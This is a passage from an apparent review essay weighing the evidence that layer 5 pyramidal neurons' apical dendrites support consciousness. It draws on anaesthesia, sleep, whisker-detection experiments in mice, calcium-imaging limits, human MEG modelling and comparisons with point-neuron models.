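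A general increase in inhibition does not seem to explain decoupling either. Kordas describes a study of mouse visual cortex under isoflurane, with three to seven mice per comparison, in which inhibitory transmission fell. Excitatory transmission to pyramidal cells hardly changed, while excitatory transmission to inhibitory cells weakened. Inhibition could still have increased in particular places, such as the tuft.

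### Layer 5 cells that fire together

Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022), in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, examined the activity of unstimulated mouse neurons under anaesthesia. They used calcium imaging, in which active cells glow more brightly as calcium enters them. Kordas reports nine awake mice and eight for each anaesthetic.

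Under different anaesthetics, the layer 5 pyramidal neurons became active at the same moments, even when they were far apart. These moments came at irregular intervals. The synchrony appeared as the mice lost consciousness and ended as they recovered. No other type of cortical cell became consistently synchronised, and the cortical neurons that send signals to the layer 5 cells did not show the same synchrony.

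Suzuki and Aru cite this study as support for decoupling. They accurately describe the apical dendrites as "desynchronized from their somas" (cell bodies), though the phrase could wrongly suggest that the dendrites were disorganised or quiet. Bharioke and colleagues found synchronous activity within both the apical and the basal dendrites, but only the basal dendrites stayed synchronised with the cell bodies. The cells' output did not follow the coordinated activity in the apical dendrites, which is close to what dendritic integration theory predicts.

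Suzuki and Aru go further and write that the mismatch between dendrite and cell body coincided with the loss and recovery of consciousness, and that no other cell type showed it. In their abstract, Bharioke and colleagues make both claims about the synchrony among layer 5 cells, not about the mismatch within them. The mismatch also doesn't show that signals from the tuft failed to reach the cell body, because the cell body could have been following stronger input from elsewhere.

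Bharioke and colleagues propose that brain-wide synchrony among layer 5 cells, which provide much of the cortex's output, may contribute to unconsciousness. Thousands of cells firing together can transmit less information than thousands firing independently. This could impair the brain's processing even if every apical dendrite stayed coupled to its cell body, so the study supports at least two explanations of how consciousness is lost.

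Synchrony under anaesthesia may not be unique to layer 5. Lissek, Obenhaus and colleagues (2016), in *General Anesthetic Conditions Induce Network Synchrony and Disrupt Sensory Processing*, imaged up to 30 neurons at a time in layers 2 and 3 of the mouse touch cortex and found that a high dose of isoflurane synchronised them. Bharioke and colleagues looked for synchrony that was consistent across anaesthetics, so the two results could both hold if upper-layer cells synchronise only locally or only at some doses.

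What counts as synchrony also matters. Under deep anaesthesia, the cortex can alternate between bursts of activity and near silence. *Isoflurane-Induced Burst Suppression Is a Thalamus-Modulated, Focal-Onset Rhythm* used fast imaging to track these bursts across the cortex of rats. Each burst began in one spot, which varied from burst to burst, and typically spread across the whole cortex in less than 100 milliseconds, so quickly that it looked like a single simultaneous event. Neighbouring neurons remained unsynchronised during the burst.

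### The ketamine objection

Some people who cannot respond under an anaesthetic are having experiences, and this is especially common with ketamine. In a human study that Kordas reviews, volunteers who were unresponsive under ketamine later described vivid experiences, while those who were unresponsive under propofol or xenon did not. The cortex of the ketamine group also kept responding to stimulation in complex ways, as it does in people who are awake.

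If ketamine decoupled the layer 5 cells of these volunteers, as ketamine with xylazine did in mice, then the volunteers had rich experiences while their apical dendrites were disconnected. Coupling would then not be necessary for experience. Defenders of the dendritic theories therefore have to argue that the mouse result does not apply to the volunteers.

Defenders of the theory could reply that the mice may have been anaesthetised to a depth at which people would report no experience, since Kordas notes that deeper ketamine anaesthesia also makes cortical activity slower and less complex. For this reply to work, coupling would have to survive the loss of responsiveness and fail only at higher doses. Experimenters could test this by raising the dose gradually while stimulating the tufts.

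The xylazine may also be responsible for the decoupling, since it reduces the release of noradrenaline, which could make calcium spikes harder to trigger. If xylazine caused most of the decoupling, the result would be weak evidence about ketamine. A simple test would be to give mice each drug separately.

Human cells, with their longer apical dendrites, may respond to the same drug differently from the cells of other species. Kordas reports that ketamine's effects on cortical responses vary by region. The optical probe lights only a small part of the cortex at a time, so cells could remain coupled elsewhere, perhaps in enough areas to support experience.

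Evidence about ketamine's effects on other cells is mixed. Kordas describes a comparison in which isoflurane, propofol and ketamine all reduced overall activity in mouse cortex at similar depths of sedation. Unlike the other two, ketamine made a subset of excitatory cells more active, which might be how experience persists. But it also preferentially activated SOM cells, the inhibitory cells that act on apical dendrites. This is some reason to expect ketamine to decouple dendrites even without xylazine.

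The theory attributes hallucinations to apical drive. It could explain the volunteers' experiences the same way only if their cells were in a very different state from those of the anaesthetised mice, in which the tuft could hardly make the cell fire.

These replies are plausible enough that the objection doesn't refute the theories, but each still needs an experiment to test it. Meanwhile, the objection weakens the support that the 2020 study gives the theories. If a mouse on ketamine and xylazine might be having experiences, which it can't report after waking, then its decoupled cells are evidence only that decoupling accompanies unresponsiveness.

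The same uncertainty affects other anaesthetics to a lesser extent. Kordas points out that anaesthetics can prevent people from forming memories through a mechanism partly separate from the one that sedates them, so someone who remembers nothing afterwards may still have experienced something at the time.

### Spindles in non-REM sleep

Natural sleep provides a drug-free test. Sleepers alternate between rapid eye movement (REM) sleep and non-REM sleep, which includes the deepest stages. Non-REM sleep contains large slow waves and spindles, which are short runs of faster rhythmic activity. People woken from non-REM sleep tend to report less experience, although they sometimes report dreams.

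Seibt, Richard and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical dendritic activity correlates with spindle-rich oscillations during sleep in rodents*, used optical fibres to measure calcium in the cortex of 28 freely moving rats. In 11 of them, the signal combined the activity of hundreds of layer 5 dendrites. It fluctuated most during a spindle-rich stage at the end of non-REM episodes that lasted about 44 seconds on average. During non-REM sleep, dendritic activity rose and fell with the strength of brain waves in the spindle range (9–16 cycles per second). Neurons in layers 2 and 3 showed no such relationship.

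To see whether this activity affected the cells' output, the team placed electrodes beside 23 layer 5 cell bodies in two rats. The cells fired at much the same rate during spindles as before or after them. Dendrites became more active and more synchronised with one another, but the cell bodies apparently did not respond.

The evidence is indirect, however, because the team did not record from the dendrite and cell body of the same neuron at the same time. They also imaged single cells in mice, using three animals for dendrites and three for cell bodies. About three quarters of the cell bodies became more active when spindle-range waves were stronger. The proportion was roughly the same for dendrites, but the relationship was weaker in cell bodies. Seibt and colleagues suspected that nearby inhibitory cells had contaminated the cell-body signal. The relationship disappeared when they imaged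 only layer 5 pyramidal neurons, which supports their suspicion.

Suzuki and Aru conclude from this study and the anaesthesia experiments that decoupling is "the common cellular mechanism" of unconsciousness in both conditions. They add that pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 showed no mismatch between dendrite and cell body. But Seibt and colleagues compared those layers with layer 5 dendrites and report no comparison between the dendrites and cell bodies of the layer 2 and 3 neurons, so their results do not show that the mismatch is specific to layer 5.

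The mechanism in sleep may also differ from the one in anaesthesia. Under anaesthesia, Suzuki and Larkum saw the signal fade along the dendrite. Seibt and colleagues think it is more likely that inhibitory cells act near the cell body during sleep spindles and stop it from firing. Inhibition at the cell body would oppose feedforward input as well as feedback, so it would not explain a selective loss of feedback.

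Spindles take up only a small part of non-REM sleep, each lasting between half a second and three seconds. Dendritic calcium did not follow the slow waves at all. A study that *The Engram's Dark Horse* reviews suggests that the balance of inhibition between cell bodies and dendrites changes from moment to moment. Inhibitory cells suppressed the bodies of pyramidal cells when a spindle occurred alone, and other inhibitory cells suppressed the dendrites when a slow wave occurred alone. When the two occurred together, inhibition of the dendrites fell and excitation of the pyramidal cells increased sharply, even though inhibition of the cell bodies rose.

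So the cells may couple briefly many times during a night's non-REM sleep, and dendritic integration theory needs to explain these moments. The theory could accommodate them if they are too short, or involve too little of the thalamus and cortex, to support experience. It could also predict that non-REM dreams occur during them.

### REM sleep and dreaming

If dreaming depends on apical drive, apical dendrites should be active during REM sleep, when vivid dreams are most common, and should strongly influence the cells' output. There is good evidence that they are active. *REM sleep promotes experience-dependent dendritic spine elimination in the mouse cortex* used calcium imaging to record from the tufts of layer 5 pyramidal neurons in a visual and a frontal area. Calcium events in the tufts were more frequent and lasted longer in REM sleep than in non-REM sleep or quiet waking. These events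 resembled the dendritic spikes that depend on NMDA receptors.

*Paradoxical somatodendritic decoupling supports cortical plasticity during REM sleep* (Aime et al., 2022) found that the dendrites and cell bodies of pyramidal neurons in the mouse prefrontal cortex decoupled in REM sleep. One group of inhibitory cells suppressed the cell bodies, reducing the neurons' output, while VIP cells released the dendrites from inhibition.

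Aime and colleagues think this arrangement helps the brain learn. They used light to suppress dendritic activity only during REM sleep, and the mice failed to learn to tell danger signals from safety signals. When the researchers instead released the cell bodies from inhibition, the mice got better at telling them apart. The dendrites seem to change their synapses in response to input, while the cell bodies mostly keep that activity from affecting the rest of the brain.

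In a conference abstract, *Somato-dendritic decoupling in the retrosplenial cortex neurons during REM sleep*, Borsa, Aime and Adamantidis (2024) report a similar pattern in an area near the back of the brain's midline, where dendritic activity rose while activity in the cell bodies fell. The inhibitory circuit was somewhat different there, since they found no sign of the connections through which VIP cells would release the dendrites from inhibition. The two studies share an author, so replication by another group would be useful.

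An active thalamus does not guarantee that the cells stay coupled. In the 2020 experiment, coupling depended on the higher-order thalamus. But Aime and colleagues found that in REM sleep, neurons in the central medial thalamus, which has wide connections to the cortex, mostly drove the change in inhibition that decouples the cells. Perhaps different thalamic nuclei have opposite effects, or one nucleus has different effects in waking and sleep.

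Acetylcholine presents a similar problem. The 2020 experiment suggests that muscarinic receptors must be active for the dendrite to couple to the cell body. According to *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, acetylcholine is high in REM sleep, while noradrenaline and serotonin are low. Based on acetylcholine alone, the two should be coupled in REM. Low noradrenaline could work against coupling, but the tufts seem to produce many calcium events anyway. Inhibition of the cell body is a better candidate for the cause of disconnection, because it can stop the cell from firing even when input from the dendrite would otherwise make it fire.

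The findings can be partly reconciled with apical drive because researchers use "decoupling" for different observations. In the 2020 experiment, it meant that a signal delivered to the tuft no longer made the cell fire. For REM sleep, it meant that dendrites were more active and cell bodies less active. A strongly inhibited cell might fire only rarely, but its tuft could still cause those few spikes, and they might be enough to produce the contents of a dream.

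But this defence also applies to the evidence from spindles, where dendrites likewise became active and the cell bodies did not follow. If that pattern does not show that tufts lack influence in REM sleep, it does not show it in non-REM sleep either. If it does show it in both, then decoupling does not distinguish REM sleep, which has the most vivid dreams, from non-REM sleep, which has fewer.

Alternatively, decoupling may differ between brain areas. The recordings that show it in REM sleep come from prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex. In the touch cortex, Seibt and colleagues found that calcium in layer 5 cell bodies was highest in REM sleep, although inhibitory cells may have contributed to that signal. Firing rates they measured with electrodes stayed fairly steady across waking and sleep. So cells in sensory areas might remain coupled and produce dream images while other areas decouple.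 Testing this would require recording from both the dendrite and cell body of the same cells, in several areas, during REM sleep.

It is also uncertain whether mice dream. A defender of apical drive could say that a mouse in REM sleep may have no experiences, in which case decoupling would be no surprise. But given the same uncertainty, the defender could not use the mouse's active tufts as evidence for apical drive in human dreams.

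### Cause, accompaniment or weaker input

Anaesthesia seems to reduce the input to apical dendrites as well as what they pass on. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports simultaneous recordings from the dendrites and cell bodies of layer 5 neurons in mice. Under anaesthesia, dendritic activity fell well below the level predicted from cell-body activity, based on the relationship between the two in awake mice. Activating a type of inhibitory cell in layer 1 also reduced dendritic activity more than cell-body activity.

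The researchers think the effect of anaesthesia is consistent with weaker feedback from other areas. Weaker feedback alone cannot explain the 2020 result, because light supplied the signal in that experiment. Under anaesthesia, it is likely that less feedback reaches the tuft and that less of what arrives gets through to the cell body. Either way, feedback loses its effect on the cell's output, but the two changes explain unconsciousness differently. If the areas that send feedback fail first, decoupling may be one of several consequences of that failure rather than the event that ends consciousness.

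Sleep gives better evidence than anaesthesia that dendrites can decouple from cell bodies while feedback continues. During non-REM spindles and REM sleep, the dendrites are very active, so a lack of input cannot explain why the cell bodies don't become similarly active. Decoupling in REM sleep is a problem for the theories, because people often dream then, and dreams are conscious experiences.

A more direct test of causation would be to decouple layer 5 cells across most of the cortex in an otherwise awake animal. If decoupling causes unconsciousness, the animal should lose consciousness without an anaesthetic. Researchers could also try to keep the cells coupled while giving an anaesthetic and see whether the animal stays awake. In the 2020 experiment, blocking receptors or silencing the thalamus showed what controls coupling, but not whether coupling controls consciousness.

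One result comes fairly close to the second test. Suzuki and Aru cite an experiment in which drugs that activated acetylcholine receptors in the medial prefrontal cortex made animals recover from anaesthesia sooner. This fits their view of muscarinic receptors. But acetylcholine also affects inhibitory cells and the general excitability of the cortex, and either effect might wake an animal. The experiment would be stronger evidence about dendrites if researchers could show that animals woke sooner only when the dendrites had recoupled with the cell bodies.

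In monkeys, the level of consciousness correlates with activity in the central thalamus and the deep layers of the cortex, which include layer 5. Decoupling in the cortex might silence the thalamus, a silent thalamus might decouple the cortex, or an anaesthetic might act on both at once. If thalamic activity and coupling in the cortex support each other, as Suzuki and Aru propose, which fails first could differ between drugs.

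Decoupling could also mainly reflect disconnection from the surroundings rather than a loss of experience. People can have vivid experiences in REM sleep and under ketamine while responding little to their surroundings, and mouse experiments have found forms of decoupling in both conditions. Because layer 5 cells carry much of the cortex's output, a change in their firing might stop an animal from acting on what it perceives without ending its experience.

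Kordas reports that brain-wave measures once thought to indicate unconsciousness often tracked whether people were connected to their surroundings. None of the measures examined was specific to experience. In a trial with 160 healthy men, activity in the thalamus distinguished connected from disconnected states under propofol, dexmedetomidine and sevoflurane, but not under a form of ketamine.

The disconnection account also has gaps. It assumes that the mixture of ketamine and xylazine has the same effect as ketamine alone, and that the decoupling seen in the REM sleep of mice also occurs in people who dream. It also has to explain why losing feedback at the tuft would disconnect an animal from the outside world when sensory signals still reach the cell body. But it fits the ketamine and REM results without the extra assumptions about dose or brain area that dendritic integration theory needs.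 Deciding between them would require evidence from states in which people are equally unresponsive but differ in whether they report an experience.

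## Do apical dendrites shape perception in awake animals?

Anaesthesia and sleep change so much in the brain at once that it is hard to isolate what the dendrites contribute. Experiments on awake animals allow a narrower comparison. A researcher can move a mouse's whisker so slightly that the mouse responds on only some trials. Because the stimulus is the same each time, differences in cortical activity between trials with and without a response may help explain the response. Two experiments of this type, both involving Larkum, provide the best evidence that apical dendrites affect perception.

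### Touch at the edge of detection

Takahashi, Oertner and colleagues (2016), in *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception*, trained mice to lick when a whisker moved. Some movements were too weak to detect reliably and others were easy to detect. A psychometric curve plots how often a mouse licks against the strength of the movement, and the detection threshold is the strength at which the curve rises past a fixed level, such as half. During the task, the team measured calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons in the primary touch cortex. They used a fast two-photon microscope, which can image fluorescence well below the surface of living tissue.

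Aru and colleagues recount that the calcium signal rose with the strength of the movement, much as licking did. At threshold, where the same movement only sometimes produced a lick, the signal predicted whether the animal would lick. Most cells did not contribute. Larkum reports in *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception*, a talk abstract with the same title as the article, that an increase in about 20% of layer 5 pyramidal neurons and a decrease in about 5% predicted the response.

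A dendrite might show more calcium on these trials only because its cell body fired harder and sent spikes back up the trunk, so the team manipulated dendritic activity. Mice needed a stronger whisker movement to respond when a drug suppressed the dendrites, and a weaker one was enough when light excited them. The light also produced false alarms, in which a mouse licked although no whisker had moved.

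*A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (Whyte, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from electrodes beside the cell bodies. The cells fired bursts on trials when the mouse licked, whether or not it had been touched, and not on trials when it failed to lick. So the bursts followed the mouse's response more closely than they followed the stimulus. The paper's summary comes partly from people who developed the theory, since Whyte's co-authors include Larkum and Aru.

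### Which layer 5 cells matter

One class of layer 5 pyramidal neurons projects mainly to other cortical areas, and the other projects to structures below the cortex (*Neocortical layer 5 subclasses*, 2022). Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues used genetically modified mice to study each class separately (*Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception*, 2020). They found that detection depended almost exclusively on the apical dendrites of the cells that project below the cortex.

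The researchers in these experiments also silenced the posteromedial nucleus, the same part of the higher-order thalamus that Suzuki and Larkum silenced in their work on anaesthesia. Whyte and colleagues report that this raised the detection threshold, as suppressing the dendrites did. In their computer model of the experiment, inhibiting the dendrite makes a calcium spike harder to start, while inhibiting the thalamus mostly stops activity from passing between the dendrite and the cell body.

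These results fit dendritic integration theory well. The cells that mattered are the type Aru and colleagues had chosen as the most likely to support consciousness, and the thalamic nucleus is part of the loop they proposed. But the same cells also project to the superior colliculus and the striatum, which help to select and start movements. The results could therefore look the same whether these cells help the mouse feel a touch or help it decide to lick.

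### What a lick can show about experience

Aru and colleagues suggest, as a "bold but highly plausible" reading of the false alarms, that light on the dendrites made the mouse feel a touch that was not there. The light might instead have made the mouse more ready to lick. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such tasks, shows why we cannot tell from the licks alone which explanation is right.

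The theory assumes that each trial gives the animal a certain amount of evidence, which varies randomly, and that the animal responds when the evidence exceeds a criterion. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread on both kinds of trial, the animal's sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of trials with a touch on which the mouse licks, and F is the proportion of trials without a touch on which it licks. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a mouse licks on 50% of trials with a touch and 16% of trials without one, which makes d′ about 1. With the light on, it licks on 69% and 31%, and d′ is still about 1. The light could have added half a standard deviation of evidence to every trial, as a phantom touch would, or lowered the criterion by the same amount, because either change would produce the same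 lick rates.

The light acted on a sensory area, which is some reason to prefer the phantom touch explanation. A better test would have the mouse lick left for a touch on one whisker and right for a touch on another. A general readiness to lick should increase errors in both directions, while a phantom touch should produce licks on the side assigned to the whisker whose dendrites are under the light.

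Even this test would show only that the light produced something the brain treats as a touch. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can point to objects they say they cannot see, so a sensory signal can guide behaviour without the person reporting any experience of it. Researchers discover this by asking people where the object is and whether they saw it. A mouse that has learned only to lick gives one response, which could answer either question. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception*, a review, treats the 2016 experiment as evidence that dendritic calcium spikes cause perceptual decisions, but only as consistent with their being a neural correlate of perception.

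The experiments also do not show that detection requires the dendrites. Suppressing them shifted the threshold, but a strong enough movement still produced a lick. Defenders of the theories could reply that the drug left some dendritic activity intact, or that the mouse responded to strong movements without experiencing them. The second reply is hard to test in a mouse, and anyone who makes it can no longer assume that licks indicate experience, an assumption the positive evidence depends on.

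### Does the dendrite do anything by itself?

If the apical dendrite does separate work, we might expect it to be active at different times from the cell body. Two groups looked for such differences in the visual cortex of awake mice and found few.

In *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2019) imaged the cell body and upper trunk of the same neurons almost simultaneously in five mice. They detected dendritic activity in 156 of 157 pairs of cell body and trunk. In a typical neuron, more than 80% of the calcium events in either part overlapped with an event in the other. The events that did not overlap were small, so about 97% of the activity was shared when the team weighted events by size and duration. The cells were more active when the mice watched films or ran, but neither changed the correlation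 between dendrite and cell body.

In *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019) measured the signal further out, in the tuft, by imaging 70 branches of 14 neurons in six mice. Activity in branches of the same neuron had an average correlation of 0.92, and fewer than 3% of calcium events occurred in one branch and not in another. Visual patterns and running again made no difference.

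Almost every event in the tuft also appeared at the cell body, but about 40% of events at the cell body disappeared before they reached the far end of the tuft. Most of these were small, and Francioni and colleagues concluded from recordings in brain slices that they were probably isolated or slow spikes that faded on their way up the trunk. Some fairly large events disappeared too, which suggests that something, perhaps inhibition, actively blocks them.

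The imaging results could be explained if the dendrite only echoes bursts that begin near the cell body, but this would not explain the effect of manipulating dendrites in the touch cortex. If the tuft is almost never active without the cell body, an observer who knows what the cell body is doing learns little from the tuft, which seems to count against the dendrite as a separate processor. But if the dendrite were only an echo, suppressing it should not have made a mouse less likely to respond to a weak touch.

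The theories also predict high correlation when the dendrite and cell body are coupled. If feedback to the dendrite helps the cell fire a burst, and the burst sends spikes back into the dendrite, both will be active together whichever became active first. A dendrite can therefore perform a separate operation, such as determining whether one spike becomes three, even if its activity closely tracks the cell body's. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues themselves concluded that active dendritic integration is widespread in the cortex rather than a rare response to special coincidences. The contrast with sleep also supports the theories, because in some sleeping animals the dendrites become active while the cell bodies do not.

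The events that disappeared on the way to the tuft can also fit apical amplification. A few slow spikes with no calcium spike would be an unamplified response, which is expected under the theory when a cell's signal is not currently relevant. But amplification in the theory selects some signals over others, so the relationship between dendrite and cell body should change with what the animal is doing, and in these experiments it did not. The mice only watched or ran, so a task that requires attention to one stimulus over another would be a fairer test.

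In *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making* (Kerlin, Mohar and colleagues, 2019), mice felt a pole with their whiskers, waited two seconds, and licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. About 15% of the activity in the tufts of five layer 5 neurons in a motor area was independent of the trunk, while about 4% of the activity in the dendrites of layer 2 and 3 neurons was independent of the cell body. Much of the independent activity began with an event throughout the cell and then continued in one branch for up to several seconds. Tufts may therefore have more activity of their own during decisions, but the motor area or the method of analysis could also explain the difference from the visual cortex.

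The responses of dendrites and cell bodies can also diverge over days. Gillon, Pina and colleagues (2024), in *Responses to Pattern-Violating Visual Stimuli Evolve Differently Over Days*, showed mice sequences of images that occasionally broke a familiar pattern. Over three sessions on different days, cell bodies became less sensitive to the violations, while the far ends of apical dendrites became more sensitive. The dendrites and cell bodies seem to process the violations separately, but the team imaged the two in different animals, with only three mice for each in layer 5. It is hard to see how their responses could diverge this way if every cell had the near-perfect match found in 2019, unless the divergence involves small signals that contribute little to the overall correlation.

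### What calcium imaging may miss

Calcium is an indirect measure of voltage, and Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues showed in brain slices how much it can miss. They put electrodes into neurons containing the same fluorescent indicator, produced known voltages, and measured the indicator's light.

- Voltage changes in the dendrite that were too small to start a spike produced almost no signal. Feedback could therefore bring many tufts close to threshold, and influence which cells fire a burst, without appearing in the images.
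- Spikes at the cell body produced little signal unless they came in rapid succession. Ten spikes at 200 per second lit up both the cell body and the dendrite, whereas slower spikes did not.
- A dendritic spike started by current in the dendrite also lit up both ends. The images cannot show where such an event began.

The second point probably exaggerates the agreement between dendrite and cell body. If the indicator mainly detects bursts in the cell body and calcium spikes in the dendrite, it detects the events that the firing mechanism couples and misses much of the rest. The 97% figure is a share of the activity that the indicator could detect. Francioni and colleagues used a more sensitive version of the indicator for most of their comparisons and found more events that failed to reach the dendrite.

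Timing is another limitation. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues imaged each depth about once every 65 milliseconds. In Larkum's slices, the sequence from the first spike to the burst took a small fraction of that. Calcium signals also add up, and some lasted for minutes. Researchers would need to record voltage at both ends to see whether tuft input arrived before a burst and changed it. Kerlin and colleagues also note that the dendrite may alter the size of its response during an event that involves the whole cell, and that a count of independent events would miss this change.

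These limits weaken the case against dendrites working separately, but they are not evidence that dendrites do so. That evidence still comes mainly from experiments in which researchers change the dendrite and look for an effect on the cell or the animal.

### Sensory input at the calcium zone

Much of the argument so far treats activity in the apical dendrite as a sign of feedback. In his talk abstract, Larkum acknowledges that the 2016 study was based on this hypothesis but did not directly address where the input came from. Some of that input may come straight from the senses.

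Bast, Guest and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, mapped synapses from the part of the thalamus that relays whisker signals to the cortex. They labelled its axons with a virus in 26 rats and examined ten layer 5 cells of the type that projects below the cortex. About 60% of the thalamic synapses were on branches near the cell body, as expected under the usual scheme of feedforward input. But the synapses were densest on the apical trunk, about 100 micrometres below its main branching point and close to where calcium spikes start. This peak was near the branching point whether that point was in layer 2, 3 or 4. In the other cell types they examined, the overlap between axons and dendrites was enough to predict where the synapses were, which suggests that thalamic axons specifically target this part of the trunk.

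Before they mapped the synapses, the team had blown air at the rats' whiskers and recorded from 25 cells of the type that projects below the cortex, including the ten they later mapped. Most responses were single spikes, while 8% were bursts of two and 3% bursts of three. To find out how the bursts arose, Bast and colleagues built 68 detailed models from three of the cells, placed them in a model of the surrounding cortex, and tested the predicted mechanism by manipulating the real cells. Thalamic input to the calcium zone was reliable but weak. It arrives quickly and brings the zone closer to threshold, so that other inputs, including some that arrived before the touch, can help start a calcium spike.

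The mechanism that Larkum found in slices works best when the two inputs are a few milliseconds apart, but *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* describes an experiment in which the feedback returned too long after the feedforward signal to coincide with it. A direct thalamic signal could avoid this delay because it doesn't pass through other cortical areas. Feedback that is already present when a touch occurs could also avoid it.

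It also makes the dendritic signal in the detection experiments harder to interpret. Some of the extra calcium on trials when a mouse responded could reflect a stronger signal from the whisker, with feedback playing a smaller part. The experiments would still show that changing the dendrites changes behaviour, but they would be weaker evidence that perception depends on combining feedback with feedforward input.

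Dendritic integration theory is probably compatible with this finding, because the cell still combines several streams of input in more than one zone. The finding is harder to reconcile with apical amplification, which holds that input near the cell body carries the signal and apical input provides the context. The same thalamic axons seem to deliver the signal to both places, so a synapse's location is not a reliable guide to its role. Marvan and colleagues could define the two roles by how an input affects the cell's output, which would preserve the theory but make it harder to test from anatomy.

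Bast and colleagues worked with anaesthetised rats, so the mechanism may operate differently in awake ones. If calcium spikes in the apical dendrite contributed to the bursts, that would also count against the simple view that anaesthesia completely disconnects the dendrite from the cell body. Perhaps input at the calcium zone still gets through when input from the more distant tuft does not.

### Evidence from people

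Human volunteers can report whether they heard a sound, which removes one of the main difficulties with mice, but researchers can rarely record from inside human neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that currents in the brain produce outside the head. These fields come mostly from the apical dendrites of tens of thousands of pyramidal neurons acting together, so MEG provides indirect evidence about what those dendrites are doing.

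Fernandez Pujol, Blundon and Dykstra (2023), in *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity*, modelled MEG recordings from an earlier experiment in which people listened for a repeating tone hidden among many random ones. When listeners detected the tone, but not when they missed it, their auditory cortex produced an extra response called the auditory awareness negativity, roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds after the tone.

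The researchers used a computer model of a patch of cortex with pyramidal and inhibitory cells in layers 2/3 and 5. Input near the cell bodies represented feedforward signals, and input to the apical dendrites represented feedback from other cortical areas or the higher-order thalamus. To simulate an undetected tone, they gave the model one feedforward input at 48 milliseconds and one apical input at 84 milliseconds. For a detected tone, they added a second apical input at 169 milliseconds. This closely reproduced the recorded response, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Most of the added current was in layer 5, where the model's pyramidal neurons fired bursts that were nearly absent for undetected tones.

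Fernandez Pujol and colleagues consider the result consistent with cellular theories of consciousness, which include dendritic integration theory and apical amplification. The timing also fits Marvan and colleagues' estimate of when contextual signals arrive.

But the fit alone does not show that apical input causes the response. Current also flows down the dendrites when inhibitory cells act near the cell body, and a version of the model with stronger inhibition there fitted the response to detected tones fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. For undetected tones, its R² was only 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the preferred model. The researchers rejected this version mainly because its layer 5 pyramidal neurons did not fire at all, whereas the mouse experiments of Takahashi and colleagues indicated that they should. The human result is therefore not fully independent of the mouse result, and it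 does not show whether the extra input makes a person hear the tone or follows once the person has heard it.

Human dendrites may not work like those of mice. Fernandez Pujol and colleagues note that the human apical dendrite is longer and more electrically isolated from the cell body. A calcium spike in the dendrite would therefore be less likely to make the cell fire. They suggest this makes the coupling between dendrite and cell body less effective but more specific, perhaps because more conditions have to be right before the dendrite affects the output. If so, the close match between activity in the dendrite and the cell body in awake mice may not hold in people, and human dendrites may do more processing that never shows up in the cell's firing.

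The kinds of spike differ too. Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded action potentials in the dendrites of human layer 2 and 3 neurons, according to a news report from ECN Berlin, the Einstein Center's site. Larkum, who took part in the work, cautioned that researchers know almost nothing about these dendrites in other species, so the activity could be unusually complex in humans or unusually simple in rodents. Researchers also don't know how these dendrites behave when the whole brain is active.

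## What does a point neuron leave out?

In the apical dendrite theories, weak input to the tuft has no effect by itself, but it turns a single spike into a burst when the cell is already responding. A point neuron usually responds differently to the same inputs. The size of the difference depends on how long the inputs last, what happens after a spike, and how much weight the model gives to the tuft.

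### Four inputs to one cell

*Two-compartment neuronal spiking model expressing brain-state specific apical-amplification, -isolation and -drive regimes* (Pastorelli, Yegenoglu and colleagues, 2024) tunes a model to reproduce the slice experiments on BAC firing. It tests the model with four inputs: a pulse at the cell body, a pulse at the apical dendrite, both together, and a stronger apical pulse alone. The last column of this table shows how a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron responds when its weights are set to match the first two cases.

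| Input | Two-compartment model | Point neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 550 picoamperes at the cell body for 5 milliseconds | One spike | One spike |
| Apical pulse with a peak of 950 picoamperes | No spike | No spike |
| Both, with the apical pulse 5 milliseconds later | Burst of three | One spike |
| Apical pulse alone, peak of at least 1,350 picoamperes | Burst | One or more spikes if strong enough |

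The third row follows from the reset rule. The pulse at the cell body makes the point neuron fire, which resets its voltage to the resting level or below. The apical pulse arrives after the first pulse has ended, so it fails to raise the voltage from there to threshold, as it did from rest when it came alone.

In the two-compartment model, the reset does not change the dendrite's voltage, so the spike and the apical pulse can together trigger a calcium spike.

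But a point neuron can produce the same pattern of none, one and three spikes if the inputs last longer. For example, the neuron could have a time constant of 20 milliseconds and reset to rest after each spike. If current is measured in multiples of the smallest steady current that makes the neuron fire, a current of 1.1 lasting 50 milliseconds produces one spike, after about 48 milliseconds, and a current of 0.9 produces none. Together they make 2.0, and the neuron fires about every 14 milliseconds, giving three spikes. A modeller could also get extra spikes from brief pulses by resetting the voltage to a point above rest, so the second pulse doesn't have to raise it as far to trigger a spike.

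A response greater than the sum of its parts therefore doesn't prove that a dendrite is involved, because any neuron with a threshold can respond this way to two inputs that arrive together. But a point neuron can't treat the two inputs differently. If the extra 0.9 came from the senses instead of from feedback, the neuron would still fire three spikes. The layer 5 cells in Larkum's slices responded differently to the two inputs, and Pastorelli and colleagues built this difference into their model by rejecting every candidate that produced calcium spikes without apical input.

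### A fixed exchange rate

Suppose a point neuron receives a somatic input Is, near the cell body, and an apical input Id. Its firing rate is

rate = F(a·Is + b·Id)

where a and b are the weights of the two inputs and F is any curve that converts total input into a rate. A small increase in Id changes the rate by b times the slope of F, and an equal increase in Is changes it by a times the same slope. Wherever the rate is changing at all, the relative effect of the two inputs is b/a. A steeper or more curved F makes both inputs more effective and leaves their ratio alone.

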